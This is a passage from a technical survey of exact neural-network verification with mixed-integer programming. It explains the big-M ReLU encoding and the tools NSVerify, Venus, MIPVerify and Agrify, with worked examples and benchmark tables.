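At radius 1.2 the running example is safe, but even the linear program with the tightest triangle for each ReLU proves safety only at radii below 1.0. To decide whether the example is safe at radii between 1.0 and 1.5, a verifier has to represent the ReLUs exactly. *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks* (Lomuscio and Maganti, 2017) does this by adding one on/off variable per ReLU. This turns the question into a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Good general-purpose MILP solvers already existed. In 2018, Lomuscio's group at Imperial College London released NSVerify, a tool based on this encoding.

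### The big-M encoding

Let z be the value entering a ReLU and a its output, as before. Add a variable δ that can only be 0 or 1, and choose a large constant M. Four inequalities then describe the ReLU:

- a ≥ z
- a ≥ 0
- a ≤ z + M(1 − δ)
- a ≤ Mδ

Here δ = 1 means that the neuron is on. (Lomuscio and Maganti use the opposite labels, which makes no difference to the result.)

When δ = 1, the inequality with 1 − δ becomes a ≤ z, which together with a ≥ z forces a = z. Since a cannot be negative, this is possible only when z ≥ 0. The remaining inequality, a ≤ M, has no effect if M ≥ z.

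When δ = 0, the constraints a ≤ 0 and a ≥ 0 force a = 0, and a ≥ z then requires z ≤ 0. The remaining constraint, 0 ≤ z + M, has no effect if z ≥ −M. So a = max(z, 0) for both values of δ. When z = 0, the solver can pick either value of δ and get the same output.

The full program consists of these inequalities for every ReLU, the equations for the weighted sums, the limits on the inputs, and a condition on the output. To test a radius, the limits keep each input within ε of x0, and the output condition is that the margin against one rival is zero or negative. Lomuscio and Maganti show that the program has a solution exactly when some allowed input produces an output that meets the condition. A solution is therefore a counterexample, and if there is none, the radius is safe against that rival. Checking every rival in a ten-class network takes nine queries, or one query with extra on/off variables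 to choose the rival.

Liu and colleagues point out that NSVerify needs no objective. The solver can stop at the first counterexample it finds, which may lie anywhere in the region and is usually not the nearest. Finding ε* therefore requires a binary search over radii, running NSVerify at each one. The alternative is to have the solver minimise the distance, as MIPVerify does.

### How a MILP solver answers the query

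Solvers handle the on/off variables by branch and bound. They first let every δ take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program. This program is a relaxation, so if it has no solution, neither does the original. If the solver finds a solution in which every δ is 0 or 1, that solution is a real counterexample. Otherwise it picks a δ with a fractional value, creates two programs, one with δ = 0 and one with δ = 1, and treats each in the same way. The search always ends because there are finitely many ways to fix the variables.

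The relaxed program has a familiar shape. Adding the two upper inequalities makes δ cancel and gives 2a ≤ z + M, or

a ≤ (z + M)/2.

This is the upper side of the triangle relaxation from the previous section, for a neuron with bounds −M and M. So the search starts from that relaxation, and each branching step replaces one neuron's triangle with one of the two straight pieces of its ReLU.

In the running example at ε = 1.2, no neuron receives a value larger than 2.4 in absolute value, so M = 2.4 is the smallest safe constant. To show the search's progress, the solver here minimises the margin at each node of the tree instead of only checking whether it can be zero or negative. Both approaches rule out the same nodes, because a node has no counterexample if its lowest margin is positive.

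At the root, a1 + a2 is at most (z1 + z2)/2 + M, which equals x1 + 2.4. The margin 3 − a1 − a2 + a3 is then at least 3 − 2.4 − 1.2 = −0.6. The input (1.2, 0) attains this bound when a1 and a2 are both 1.8 and both on/off variables are 0.75. The real values of a1 and a2 at that input are 1.2, so the solver has not found a counterexample and must branch.

The solver branches on z2. If z2 is off, then a2 = 0 and x1 ≤ x2. The first output is at most 2.4, at (1.2, 1.2), so the margin is at least 0.6 and the solver can discard this half. If z2 is on, the bound on the margin stays at −0.6. The relaxation reaches this value at (1.2, −1.2), where the second output is 2.4 and the relaxed first output is 1.2, even though z1 is 0.

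The solver therefore splits this half on z1. With both neurons on, the margin is at least 3 − 2x1, which is never below 0.6. With z2 on and z1 off, the margin is at least 3 − x1 + x2, which also has a minimum of 0.6, at (1.2, −1.2). The lowest margin in all three leaves is 0.6, so the radius is safe. The search took five nodes and did not need to branch on the third neuron, because a3 enters the margin with a plus sign and the relaxation already gives it the right lower limit.

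### Choosing M

A larger M keeps the encoding correct but weakens the relaxation. With M = 10, the root bound in the example is 3 − 10 − 1.2 = −8.2. The table gives the lowest margin at each node for both values of M, assuming the solver does not tighten M beforehand.

| Fixed so far | M = 2.4 | M = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | −0.6 | −8.2 |
| z2 off | 0.6 | −3.2 |
| z2 on | −0.6 | −4.4 |
| z2 on, z1 off | 0.6 | 0.6 |
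| z2 on, z1 on | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| z2 off, z1 off | not needed | 3 |
| z2 off, z1 on | not needed | 0.6 |

With M = 10, the solver cannot discard any branches until it has fixed both neurons, so it visits seven nodes instead of five. The difference is small here, but in a large network, a solver that can discard branches only near the bottom of the tree has to check a large share of the on/off patterns.

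An M that is too small is worse, because it makes the answer wrong. Radius 1.6 is unsafe, because at (1.6, 0) both z1 and z2 are 1.6 and the margin is −0.2. Suppose M = 1. If δ1 = 1, the encoding requires a1 = 1.6 and a1 ≤ 1. If δ1 = 0, it requires a1 = 0 and a1 ≥ 1.6. Neither is possible, so the program has no solution at this input, even though the input is a counterexample.

The same thing happens at every input where some neuron receives a value whose absolute value exceeds M. With M = 1, the only inputs left are those with |x1| + |x2| ≤ 1, and the lowest margin among them is 1, so the solver would report radius 1.6, and even radius 100, as safe. Setting M too small can only remove inputs, so any counterexample the solver returns is still genuine (up to rounding), but its proofs of safety can't be trusted.

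Lomuscio and Maganti require only that M be "sufficiently large". Liu and colleagues specify that M must be at least as large as |l| and |u| for every neuron, where l and u are proved bounds on that neuron. Interval arithmetic is enough to compute these bounds. If they are loose, M is larger than necessary and the solver's search takes longer, but the answer is still correct. The teaching version of NSVerify by Liu and colleagues computes M this way when the user has not set it. The bounds depend on the region, so a binary search needs either an M computed for the largest radius or a new M at each step. MIPVerify gives every neuron its own constants, so the neuron with the widest range does not determine the constants for all the others.

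### The 2017 experiments

Lomuscio and Maganti mainly wanted to know whether a network that controls a machine can ever produce a bad command, rather than to study adversarial examples. Most of their tests used small controllers they had trained on standard control problems. They ran the commercial solver Gurobi on a desktop computer.

| Network | Layer sizes | Time per query |
|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum on a cart | 4, 16, 16, 16, 2 | up to 0.04 s |
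| Mountain car | 2, 50, 190, 3 | up to 0.06 s |
| Pendulum | 3, 32, 32, 32, 1 | up to 0.65 s |
| Acrobot (two-link pendulum) | 6, 64, 168, 3 | up to 47.28 s |
| Reuters news topics | 1000, 512, 46 | 40.30 s |
| MNIST, final layers only | 4608, 128, 10 | 8.54 s |

(For MNIST, the paper's running text gives a time of just over 2 seconds.)

One example is a network that controls an inverted pendulum by scoring two actions, pushing the cart right or left. Lomuscio and Maganti ran four queries to check whether, in states where the cart should move right, the score for pushing right could fail to lead by a set amount. Three had no solution. The fourth covered a wider range of pole angles and speeds with the cart near the left end of its track, and the solver found a violating state in under a second. The paper describes this as the controller pushing the wrong way, but the result shows only that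 the lead was less than 10 units.

Lomuscio and Maganti present their runs on the two larger networks only as tests of scale, and these runs show little about minimal perturbations. For Reuters, they fixed all but 50 of the 1,000 inputs, and for MNIST they left out the convolutional layers, so the input was 4,608 intermediate values rather than an image. In both cases they asked the solver to find an input that they already knew existed. Proving that none exists is usually harder, since the solver has to rule out every branch.

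Because a solver rounds its numbers, a real counterexample can fail one of the inequalities by a tiny amount, and the solver would then report that no solution exists. To avoid this, Lomuscio and Maganti allowed each neuron a small violation, had the solver minimise the sum of the violations, and accepted a solution if the sum was at most 10⁻⁶ (10⁻⁴ for problems with on/off inputs). So in practice their program does have an objective, but it doesn't concern distance. The tolerance can also let through a false counterexample, which one can catch by running the network on the input the solver returns.

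### Agents in a loop with their environment

Akintunde, Lomuscio and colleagues (2018), in *Reachability Analysis for Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, introduced NSVerify as a toolkit and extended the encoding to neural network controllers that repeatedly read the state of their environment, act, and read the new state. To check whether a bad state can occur after n steps, they combine n copies of the constraints in one program, with the output of each copy connected to the input of the next. The environment must have a linear encoding too, so where its physics is not linear they train a second ReLU network to imitate it, and the solver's proof then applies to the imitation rather than to the original physics.

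They tested this on a controller that keeps a pendulum upright. The program for one step had 729 continuous variables and 246 on/off variables, and Gurobi solved it in about 50 milliseconds. The solution showed that a pendulum leaning left could exceed a set leftward speed after the controller acted. The mirror-image query had no solution, so the controller was not symmetric. In separate queries about the pendulum's angle, the size of the program grew in proportion to the number of steps, but the solving time grew much faster, from 0.06 seconds for one step to between 77 and 150 seconds for eight.

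Akintunde and colleagues also compared NSVerify with other complete verifiers on single networks. The test set, TwinStream, contains 81 properties, each requiring the tool to prove that a network's output is positive. All are true by construction, because each network subtracts one of two identical streams from the other and adds a positive constant. With a two-hour limit, NSVerify proved 63% of them, another group's implementation of the MILP approach 69%, Ehlers's verifier 64%, Reluplex 53% and an early branch-and-bound tool 30%. NSVerify had the lowest average time, 2,107 seconds, but that figure is hard to interpret because some of its runs probably failed early, perhaps by running out of memory. If its 30 unsolved properties had each counted for the full two hours, they alone would have raised the average to 2,667 seconds.

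Two later papers continued the closed-loop work. *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues, 2019) covers agents with memory, and *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2020) allows the environment to respond in more than one way.

### Venus and dependency analysis

*Efficient Verification of ReLU-Based Neural Networks via Dependency Analysis* (Botoeva, Kouvaros and colleagues, 2020) presents Venus, the group's successor to NSVerify for single networks. Venus is designed to reduce the number of on/off patterns a solver has to consider. It keeps the big-M form but computes separate bounds for each neuron and uses an on/off variable only for unstable ReLUs.

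Its new idea is to look for pairs of neurons in which the state of one fixes the state of the other. Suppose a neuron in the second layer receives a1 − a2. If the neuron that produces a2 is off, the second-layer neuron receives a1, which is never negative, so it must be on. Every dependency of this kind rules out a quarter of all on/off patterns. Venus searches for dependencies while the solver is running, because more of them appear once the solver has fixed some neurons, and adds each one to the program as an extra inequality. The search itself takes time. On MNIST, Venus was fastest when it ran the analysis at only about one in every 4,000 to 7,000 opportunities. (The running example has no such pairs. Its two impossible patterns, all three neurons on and all three off, involve three neurons at once.)

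Venus can also split the input region in half along one input at a time and solve the pieces separately. This is effective for networks with few inputs, where a few splits make many ReLUs stable, but not for images.

Botoeva and colleagues compared Venus with NSVerify under limits of one hour per query and 24 hours per set:

| Benchmark | NSVerify | Venus |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two layers of 512, radius 0.05 | 95 of 100 in 26,907 s | 100 of 100 in 5,953 s |
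| CIFAR-10, layers of 1,024, 512 and 512, radius 0.01 | 100 of 100 in 6,899 s | 100 of 100 in 857 s |
| Aircraft collision avoidance, five inputs | 6 of 172 in 24 hours | 170 of 172 in 19,643 s |

Dependency analysis explains only part of this improvement. The researchers switched it off for the collision-avoidance networks, so much of the jump from 6 to 170 came from splitting the inputs. On MNIST they ran Venus with its parts enabled separately. The plain big-M encoding with Venus's neuron bounds solved 98 queries in 13,555 seconds, about half of NSVerify's time. Adding only the dependencies reduced this to 9,729 seconds. Adding only "ideal cuts", extra inequalities from earlier work that tighten the relaxation of a neuron together with its inputs, reduced it to 6,778 seconds and solved all 100. On the queries that every version could solve, dependencies were faster than ideal cuts, averaging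 26 seconds against 36.

Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2021) introduced a second version, Venus2, in *Towards Scalable Complete Verification of Relu Neural Networks via Dependency-based Branching*. Venus2 uses the dependencies to do some of the branching itself instead of leaving it all to the solver. On hard problems, it branches on the ReLU whose state fixes the most others, then gives the solver subproblems with fewer on/off variables. It solved all 336 of their test problems within 30 minutes each, while Venus solved 275 and MIPVerify 229. The difference was largest on an MNIST network with six layers of 256 ReLUs at radius 0.05, where Venus2 gave an answer for all 25 images, Venus for three and MIPVerify for none.

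### What is still in use

The Imperial group, now called SAIL, still distributes NSVerify and Venus, though it may not maintain them. SAIL's *Software* page lists NSVerify for agents in a loop with their environment and Venus for single networks, along with the later closed-loop tools. Venus took part in the first international competition for neural network verifiers in 2020, and SAIL (2020) counted it among the top performers on several benchmarks. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021) lists it again.

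Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) list thirteen competing tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, and NSVerify, Venus and MIPVerify are not among them. The winner, α,β-CROWN, relies mainly on its own branch and bound with fast linear bounds, but for smaller networks it still writes the problem as a mixed-integer program, with tight neuron bounds that it computes beforehand.

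## The exact minimum in one optimisation: MIPVerify

MIPVerify, developed by Tjeng and colleagues, has the mixed-integer solver minimise the distance directly, so it doesn't need NSVerify's binary search over radii. If the solver finishes, it returns the nearest adversarial example and proves that no other is nearer.

### Distance as the objective

The solver minimises the distance from x to x0 under three conditions: x is a valid input, the values inside the network are the ones it computes from x, and the correct class no longer has the highest score. The second condition uses binary variables for the ReLUs, much as NSVerify does.

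The distance itself needs no on/off variables. For the l∞ norm, the program has one extra variable t and requires, for every coordinate j,

t ≥ x_j − x0_j and t ≥ x0_j − x_j.

The solver minimises t, so at the optimum t equals the largest absolute change. For the l1 norm, each coordinate gets its own t_j with the same two inequalities, and the solver minimises their sum. Both versions are linear. For the l2 norm, the solver minimises the sum of the squared changes, and the distance is the square root of the result. This objective is quadratic, and some solvers can't combine a quadratic objective with on/off variables. The free solver HiGHS is one of them, according to AMPL's *HiGHS Changelog*.

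For the running example in the l∞ norm, the whole program is to minimise t subject to

- −t ≤ x1 ≤ t and −t ≤ x2 ≤ t;
- 3 − a1 − a2 + a3 ≤ 0;
- the encoding of the three ReLUs.

Its solution is t = 1.5. The second line allows a margin of exactly zero, as does MIPVerify. According to MIPVerify's *Single Image* page, the closest adversarial example may therefore tie two classes. A user who wants a clear change of class can require the new class to lead by a set amount, which usually increases the distance slightly.

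With more than two classes, a targeted search only has to require that the target's score is at least as high as every other score, which is linear. An untargeted search requires the highest of the rival scores to reach the correct one, so the program has to encode a maximum. Let y be the maximum of scores s_1 to s_m, with proved bounds l_i and u_i on each. Every score gets an on/off variable δ_i, exactly one of which is 1, and

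- y ≥ s_i for every i;
- y ≤ s_i + (1 − δ_i)(U_i − l_i), where U_i is the highest upper bound among the other scores.

If δ_i = 1, these inequalities force y = s_i. If δ_i = 0, the second has no effect, because its right-hand side is at least U_i.

MIPVerify first removes any score that can't be the maximum. Suppose three rival scores lie in [2, 5], [1, 4] and [−3, 1.5]. The maximum is at least 2, so the third score, which is at most 1.5, can't be the maximum and needs no variable. The same encoding handles max-pooling layers, which output the largest of several neighbouring values.

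### Separate bounds for each neuron

Where NSVerify uses a single constant M, MIPVerify uses the neuron's own bounds l and u. For an unstable ReLU with input z and output a, the constraints are

- a ≥ z and a ≥ 0;
- a ≤ z − l(1 − δ);
- a ≤ uδ.

A stable ReLU needs no on/off variable.

Letting δ take any value between 0 and 1 gives back the triangle relaxation. The last constraint requires δ to be at least a/u. Because l is negative, the constraint before it is loosest when δ is as small as possible, so we can put δ = a/u. This gives a ≤ z − l + l·a/u, which rearranges to

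a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

the upper side of the triangle. The solver's search therefore starts from the same relaxation as Ehlers's linear program. With a symmetric constant it would start from a larger triangle. If a neuron's bounds are −1 and 9, for example, then at z = 0 the separate bounds allow an output of at most 0.9, while M = 9 allows 4.5.

The triangle is the tightest relaxation that uses only the total z. Tjeng and colleagues note that a tighter one exists if the program also uses the separate values that add up to z. In the running example at radius ε, x1 is at most ε, so a1 can't exceed x2 + ε and a2 can't exceed ε − x2. The triangles don't imply either inequality. At the input (ε, −ε), for example, the first triangle allows a1 = ε, although the real output is 0. Adding the two inequalities gives a1 + a2 ≤ 2ε, the constraint missing from the earlier linear program, so the relaxation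 now proves the true lowest margin of 3 − 2ε.

The ideal cuts in Venus are inequalities of this kind. Their number can double with each additional input to a neuron, so a program for a realistic network can't contain them all. *Partition-Based Formulations for Mixed-Integer Optimization of Trained ReLU Neural Networks* (Tsay, Thebelt and colleagues, 2021) divides each neuron's inputs into a few groups and builds the tightest relaxation for the group totals. Using one group is equivalent to the encoding above, and using one group per input gives the tightest relaxation of the neuron. The tests included finding the nearest adversarial example in the l1 norm. Across all the tests, the grouped encodings solved 25% more problems within an hour than the big-M encoding did.

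### Tightening the bounds in stages

MIPVerify computes l and u only over the inputs it has to consider, such as the square of radius ε around x0, rather than all possible images. A smaller region gives narrower bounds, so more ReLUs are stable.

MIPVerify can bound a neuron's value with interval arithmetic, linear programs over the relaxed network (as Ehlers did), or mixed-integer programs that encode the ReLUs exactly. The mixed-integer programs give the neuron's exact range if the solver finishes. If it stops early, the best limit it has proved so far is still a valid bound.

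Tjeng and colleagues run the quick methods first and move to a slower one only if the ReLU is still unstable, a procedure they call progressive bounds tightening. Once a ReLU is stable, better bounds would not simplify its encoding any further. MIPVerify also computes the upper bound first and skips the lower one if the upper bound is zero or negative.

A second-layer neuron added to the running example illustrates the stages. It receives k − a1 − a2 for some constant k, and ε = 1. Interval arithmetic bounds a1 + a2 by 4, the linear program bounds it by 3, and its true maximum is 2. If k = 4.5, interval arithmetic proves that the neuron is always on. Proving this requires a linear program if k = 3.5 and a mixed-integer program if k = 2.5. If k = 1.5, the neuron is unstable and needs an on/off variable.

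Tjeng and colleagues measured the value of each improvement by removing one at a time. They ran MIPVerify on the robust convolutional network that Wong and Kolter had trained, to determine whether each MNIST test image had an adversarial example within radius 0.1. MIPVerify computed the bounds with interval arithmetic and linear programs. The table gives average times per image.

| Improvement removed | Computing bounds | Main search | Total | Nodes searched | Timed out |
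|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3.44 s | 0.08 s | 3.52 s | 1.9 | 0% |
| progressive tightening | 7.66 s | 0.11 s | 7.77 s | 1.9 | 0% |
| restricted region | 1.49 s | 56.47 s | 57.96 s | 650 | 0.47% |
| separate l and u | 4,465 s | 133 s | 4,598 s | 1,279 | 3% |

Without progressive tightening, MIPVerify ran linear programs for every neuron from the start. The number of nodes stayed the same, so progressive tightening saves time without weakening the main program. Without the restricted region, MIPVerify used bounds valid for every possible image. It could compute these once, which took 3,593 seconds (not included in the table), but the main search then took about 700 times as long.

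The last row replaces l and u with −M and M, where M is the larger of |l| and u for that neuron. Most of the extra time went into computing the bounds, probably because looser triangles leave more ReLUs unstable in later layers, and each unstable ReLU needs its own linear programs. NSVerify does not run these linear programs, so the factor of 1,300 doesn't measure MIPVerify's advantage over it. In the Venus experiments, separate neuron bounds only about halved the time.

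### The radius is the unknown

These improvements depend on knowing the region in advance. A check at radius 0.1 specifies the region, but in a search for ε* the right radius is ε* itself, and the solver needs valid neuron bounds before it can start.

For images, we can fall back on the region set by the pixel limits, since no pixel can change by more than 1. The bounds over that region are valid but very wide. The running example has no limits on its inputs, so its neurons have no finite bounds until we choose a region.

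An attack can supply an upper limit on the search radius, because the solver doesn't need to search farther away than an adversarial example already found. In the running example, the attack that found (0, 3) lets us cap the radius at 3, which puts z1 and z2 in [−6, 6] and z3 in [−3, 3].

With these bounds, the first relaxation is useless because its lower bound on the distance is 0. It allows a1 + a2 to be as high as x1 + 6, and the margin reaches zero when a1 + a2 is 3 and a3 is 0, which the relaxation allows even at the starting point. The table shows how the lower bound changes as the solver fixes neurons, and how a better attack would help. An attack that found (2, 0) would justify a cap of 2, and one that found a minimal perturbation would justify a cap of 1.5.

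| Fixed so far | Cap 3 | Cap 2 | Cap 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| z1 off | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| z1 on | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| z1 and z2 both off | no solution | no solution | not needed |
| z1 off, z2 on | 1.5 | 1.5 | not needed |
| z1 on, z2 either way | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

With a cap of 3, the solver has to fix both neurons before it can finish any branch, so it visits seven nodes. With a cap of 1.5, it visits five, because the relaxation of the branch where z1 is off already gives a real adversarial example at distance 1.5, and that branch needs no further splitting. All three caps give the same answer, since any cap of at least ε* keeps a nearest adversarial example inside the region.

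A cap below ε* leaves the program with no solution, which proves the cap is a certified radius. The search can therefore start with a small cap and double it until a solution appears, without needing an attack. In the example, caps of 0.5 and 1 give no solution, and a cap of 2 gives ε* = 1.5. If at least one cap fails, the final cap is at most twice ε*. The early rounds are usually quick because more ReLUs are stable in small regions.

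The MIPVerify tutorial shows the effect of capping the perturbation size, using an MNIST image of a 7 and a network with 60 ReLUs. The smallest l∞ change that turns the 7 into a 9 is 0.046085. Finding it took 41 to 47 seconds without a cap and 14 seconds with a cap of 0.05. With a cap of 0.03, the solver proved in 0.6 seconds that there was no solution. In the uncapped runs, all 60 ReLUs received an on/off variable whichever method computed the bounds, even though using mixed-integer programs for the bounds added about five minutes. For this network, the cap therefore mattered more than the precision of the bounding method.

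How much a cap on the perturbation helps depends on the norm. For the same image, the smallest l1 change is 4.64. Capping the total change at 5 doesn't restrict any single pixel, since no pixel can change by more than 1 anyway. Linear programs can still use this cap because it is a linear constraint, but interval arithmetic applied to each pixel's range separately cannot.

*Attack-Guided Efficient Robustness Verification of ReLU Neural Networks*, by Zhu, Wang and colleagues, describes Agrify, a tool that uses an attack to set the radius automatically. Agrify runs projected gradient descent and takes the distance from the original input to the resulting adversarial example as the radius. It then computes neuron bounds within that radius by symbolic interval propagation, a form of interval arithmetic that keeps some of the dependence between neurons by carrying formulas in terms of the inputs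 from layer to layer. Finally, it uses Gurobi to solve the mixed-integer program that minimises the distance.

Zhu and colleagues tested Agrify on the first 100 MNIST test images at radius 15/255, or about 0.059. The table gives total times in seconds.

| ReLUs in network | Agrify | MIPVerify | Venus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 203 | 1,452 | 50 |
| 60 | 566 | 2,262 | 67 |
| 1,024 | 24,731 | 69,054 | 5,032 |
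| 500, trained for robustness | 1,028 | 36,495 | 36,377 |

By these totals, Agrify was between 3 and 36 times as fast as MIPVerify, while the paper's abstract gives a speedup of up to 69 times. Venus was faster than Agrify on three of the four networks, but its task was easier because it can stop at any adversarial example within the radius. The changes it returned were about as large as the radius allowed. The comparison with MIPVerify also doesn't isolate the effect of the attack, because Agrify uses a different method for the neuron bounds and MIPVerify also had a cap of 15/255.

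By default, Agrify searches only for changes that lead to the class with the second-highest score. Another class may be closer, so the distance Agrify reports is an upper bound on the untargeted ε* and may not equal it. The attack that sets the cap must also target this runner-up class. If it finds a nearby example of a third class instead, the cap may exclude every example of the runner-up, leaving the program with no solution even though the input is not safe.

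### One optimisation or repeated decisions

Minimising the distance directly avoids repeated searches, but each search in a bisection is easier. Strong, Wu and colleagues (2021) compared the two approaches in *Global optimization of objective functions represented by ReLU networks*. They first ran Marabou, a complete verifier that uses the Reluplex algorithm, as a yes-or-no verifier inside a bisection that stopped at a gap of 0.0001. They then ran it as an optimiser that keeps the best distance found so far and discards any branch that cannot improve on it. They also ran MIPVerify. Each query had a two-hour limit.

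| Minimum-distance queries | MIPVerify | Marabou with bisection | Marabou as optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 200 queries | 61 solved | 29 solved | 14 solved |
| Aircraft collision avoidance, 225 queries | 138 solved | 123 solved | 174 solved |

The MNIST networks had 10 or 20 layers and at most 800 ReLUs. The collision-avoidance queries allowed a change in only one of the five inputs. With the same underlying verifier, direct optimisation solved more of the collision-avoidance queries but fewer of the MNIST ones. MIPVerify's lead on MNIST may be due as much to its encoding and solver as to its use of a single optimisation.

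Because the radius was unknown, Strong and colleagues fixed the region at 0.05 for every MNIST image. Some queries therefore had no solution, which shows only that their targeted distance exceeds 0.05.

### What the current tool does

MIPVerify is now a package for the Julia programming language. According to its documentation, it can be used to find the closest adversarial example or to prove that none exists within a bounded family of changes. The recommended solver is Gurobi or HiGHS.

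MIPVerify minimises the l1 norm by default, so a user who wants ε* in the l∞ norm has to change that setting. By default it also searches the whole range of valid images and computes neuron bounds with mixed-integer programs, with a limit of 20 seconds for each solve. In the tutorial example, minimising the l∞ distance took 360 seconds in total with mixed-integer programs for the bounds, 44 seconds with linear programs and 52 seconds with interval arithmetic. Minimising the l2 distance took 815 seconds with linear programs for the bounds.

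The user can name one target class or several. With a cap of 0.15, finding the nearest 8 took 532 seconds and finding the nearest 9 took 45 seconds. A single search over all nine wrong classes took 102 to 107 seconds and returned the same 9. A single search can be faster than separate searches because, once the solver finds a 9 at 0.046, it can discard every branch that could only produce a more distant 8.

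While it runs, the solver keeps the nearest adversarial example found so far, which gives an upper bound on the distance, and a proved lower bound. These are the values from the tutorial's l∞ run with linear programs for the neuron bounds:

| Time | Nearest example so far | Proved lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 0.2051 | 0 |
| 19 s | 0.1084 | 0 |
| 27 s | 0.0574 | 0.0045 |
| 34 s | 0.0461 | 0.0255 |
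| 40 s | 0.0461 | 0.0324 |
| 43 s | 0.0461 | 0.0461 |

The solver found the right answer after 34 seconds and spent the remaining nine seconds proving it. An interrupted run still gives lower and upper bounds on the distance, though the lower bound may be zero. MIPVerify also describes options for stopping early at a time limit, when the lower bound passes a chosen value, when an example is closer than expected, or when the two bounds are close enough. In the last case, the reported status can be misleading. In the tutorial, a run that accepted a 40% gap ended with the status "optimal" and a lower bound of only 0.029.

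MIPVerify's *Batch Processing* page describes a function that processes a whole dataset, saves the result for each input and can resume after an interruption. It can rerun only the unresolved inputs, or only those with an adversarial example that the solver has not yet proved to be the closest.

MIPVerify can also restrict which kinds of perturbation are allowed. One option allows only blurred versions of the original image, and the solver finds the adversarial blur that changes the pixels least. Tjeng and colleagues explain that the method works for any set of perturbations that is a union of polytopes (regions with flat sides).

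### The fixed-radius results

Tjeng and colleagues compared exact distances with certified radii only on small networks, with two or three hidden layers of 20 neurons. For large networks, they reported adversarial accuracy at a fixed radius, so the unknown-radius problem does not arise. They set a limit of 20 minutes per image.

The dual bound had shown that Wong and Kolter's robust MNIST network had an error of at most 5.82% at radius 0.1. MIPVerify resolved every test image and found that the exact error was 4.38%. The dual bound had therefore failed to certify 144 safe images out of the 10,000. MIPVerify's result was the first exact adversarial accuracy for an MNIST classifier at that radius, and it took about ten hours on eight processors. More than 95% of the images needed no branching, and the hardest needed 1,387 nodes.

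The next table gives the error limits for this and other networks. Where the solver ran out of time on some images, the exact error is within the range shown.

| Network and radius | Earlier proved limit | Error found by MIPVerify | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional, trained on the dual bound, 0.1 | 5.82% | 4.38% | 3.5 s |
| The same design, trained for and tested at 0.3 | 35.03% | 25.79% | 5.1 s |
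| The same design, trained for and tested at 0.4 | 62.49% | 48.98% | 5.1 s |
| MNIST, 400 ReLUs, adversarially trained, 0.1 | 15.41% | 9.74% | 3.7 s |
| MNIST, 500 ReLUs, trained on a semidefinite bound, 0.1 | 34.77% | 14.36–30.81% | 312 s |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, trained on the dual bound, 2/255 | 53.59% | 49.84–50.20% | 22 s |
| CIFAR-10, residual, trained on the dual bound, 8/255 | 78.52% | 77.29–77.60% | 15 s |

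(The semidefinite bound comes from a different convex relaxation, which other researchers had used to train that network.)

The residual network, in which some connections skip layers, had 107,496 ReLUs. That was several orders of magnitude more than any complete verifier had handled before, and the solver timed out on only 0.31% of the images. However, the network misclassified 72.93% of the images before any alteration, and those count as errors without a search. The result showed that the encoding could handle a network of that size, but only for one whose training had made it easy to verify.

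### Unstable ReLUs and running time

Tjeng and colleagues tested two MNIST networks with the same layers and 4,804 ReLUs each. One was Wong and Kolter's, and the other was adversarially trained. At radius 0.1, MIPVerify took 3.5 seconds per image on the first, which averaged 121 unstable ReLUs per image, and 136 seconds on the second, which averaged 546.

| MNIST network at radius 0.1 | ReLUs | Unstable | Wrong classes ruled out early | Mean time |
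|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 ReLUs, adversarially trained | 400 | 55 | 4.8 | 3.7 s |
| Convolutional, trained on the dual bound | 4,804 | 121 | 6.6 | 3.5 s |
| Same layers, adversarially trained | 4,804 | 546 | 3.1 | 136 s |
| Larger convolutional, trained on the dual bound | 48,064 | 312 | 6.9 | 46 s |
| 500 ReLUs, trained on a semidefinite bound | 500 | 298 | 0 | 312 s |

The second-smallest network took the longest, and the largest had a running time in the middle of the range. The number of unstable ReLUs explains much of this, but the number of classes ruled out (fourth column) also matters. Before the main search, MIPVerify rules out any class whose score provably cannot be the highest. It could rule out none for the network with 500 ReLUs. The CIFAR-10 residual network had an average of 1,906 unstable ReLUs but took only 15 seconds, with an average of 6.9 classes ruled out. The number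 of unstable ReLUs is therefore a better guide to running time than network size, but it isn't enough to predict running time on its own.

The number of unstable ReLUs also depends on the radius. On the network that Wong and Kolter trained for radius 0.1, it rose sharply once the radius passed 0.102. It rose more gradually on the two other networks that Tjeng and colleagues examined. The fixed-radius times are therefore a limited guide to how long it takes to compute ε*. If an image is safe at radius 0.1, the search for its nearest adversarial example has to go beyond 0.1, where many of the ReLUs that training had stabilised are unstable again.

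Sparser weights also made the search easier. Many weights in the network with 500 ReLUs were close to zero, so Tjeng and colleagues set the smallest ones in each layer to zero and scaled up the rest to compensate. Removing 80% of the weights in the first layer and 25% in the second raised the test error only from 4.18% to 4.22%. The average time fell from 312 to 70 seconds, and the share of images that timed out from 16% to 3%. The proved upper bound on the adversarial error dropped from 30.81% to 18.26%, even though the solver found adversarial examples for slightly more images. The sparser network was easier to verify, but there is no evidence that it was more robust. Removing 90% of the first layer's weights raised the test error to 4.93%, and the solver found adversarial examples for 17.97% of the images, so the network had probably become worse.

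The results also depended on the solver. On Wong and Kolter's network, Gurobi resolved every image in an average of 3.5 seconds. The open-source solver Cbc took 19 seconds and could only place the error between 4.30% and 4.82%. GLPK, also open source, took 36 seconds and could only place it between 3.50% and 7.30%. With GLPK, the exact method gave a weaker upper bound than the dual bound's 5.82% and found fewer adversarial examples than a gradient attack (4.11%).

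## Closing the gap on larger networks: branch and bound with fast bounds

MIPVerify's solver solves a linear program at every node of its search, which is slow when many ReLUs are unstable. Wong and Kolter's backward pass is much faster, but in the running example a single pass cannot prove that radii between 1.0 and 1.5 are safe. Later complete verifiers combine the two methods by splitting on unstable ReLUs, as a MILP solver does, and bounding each case with a backward pass on a GPU.

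### Why better slopes are not enough

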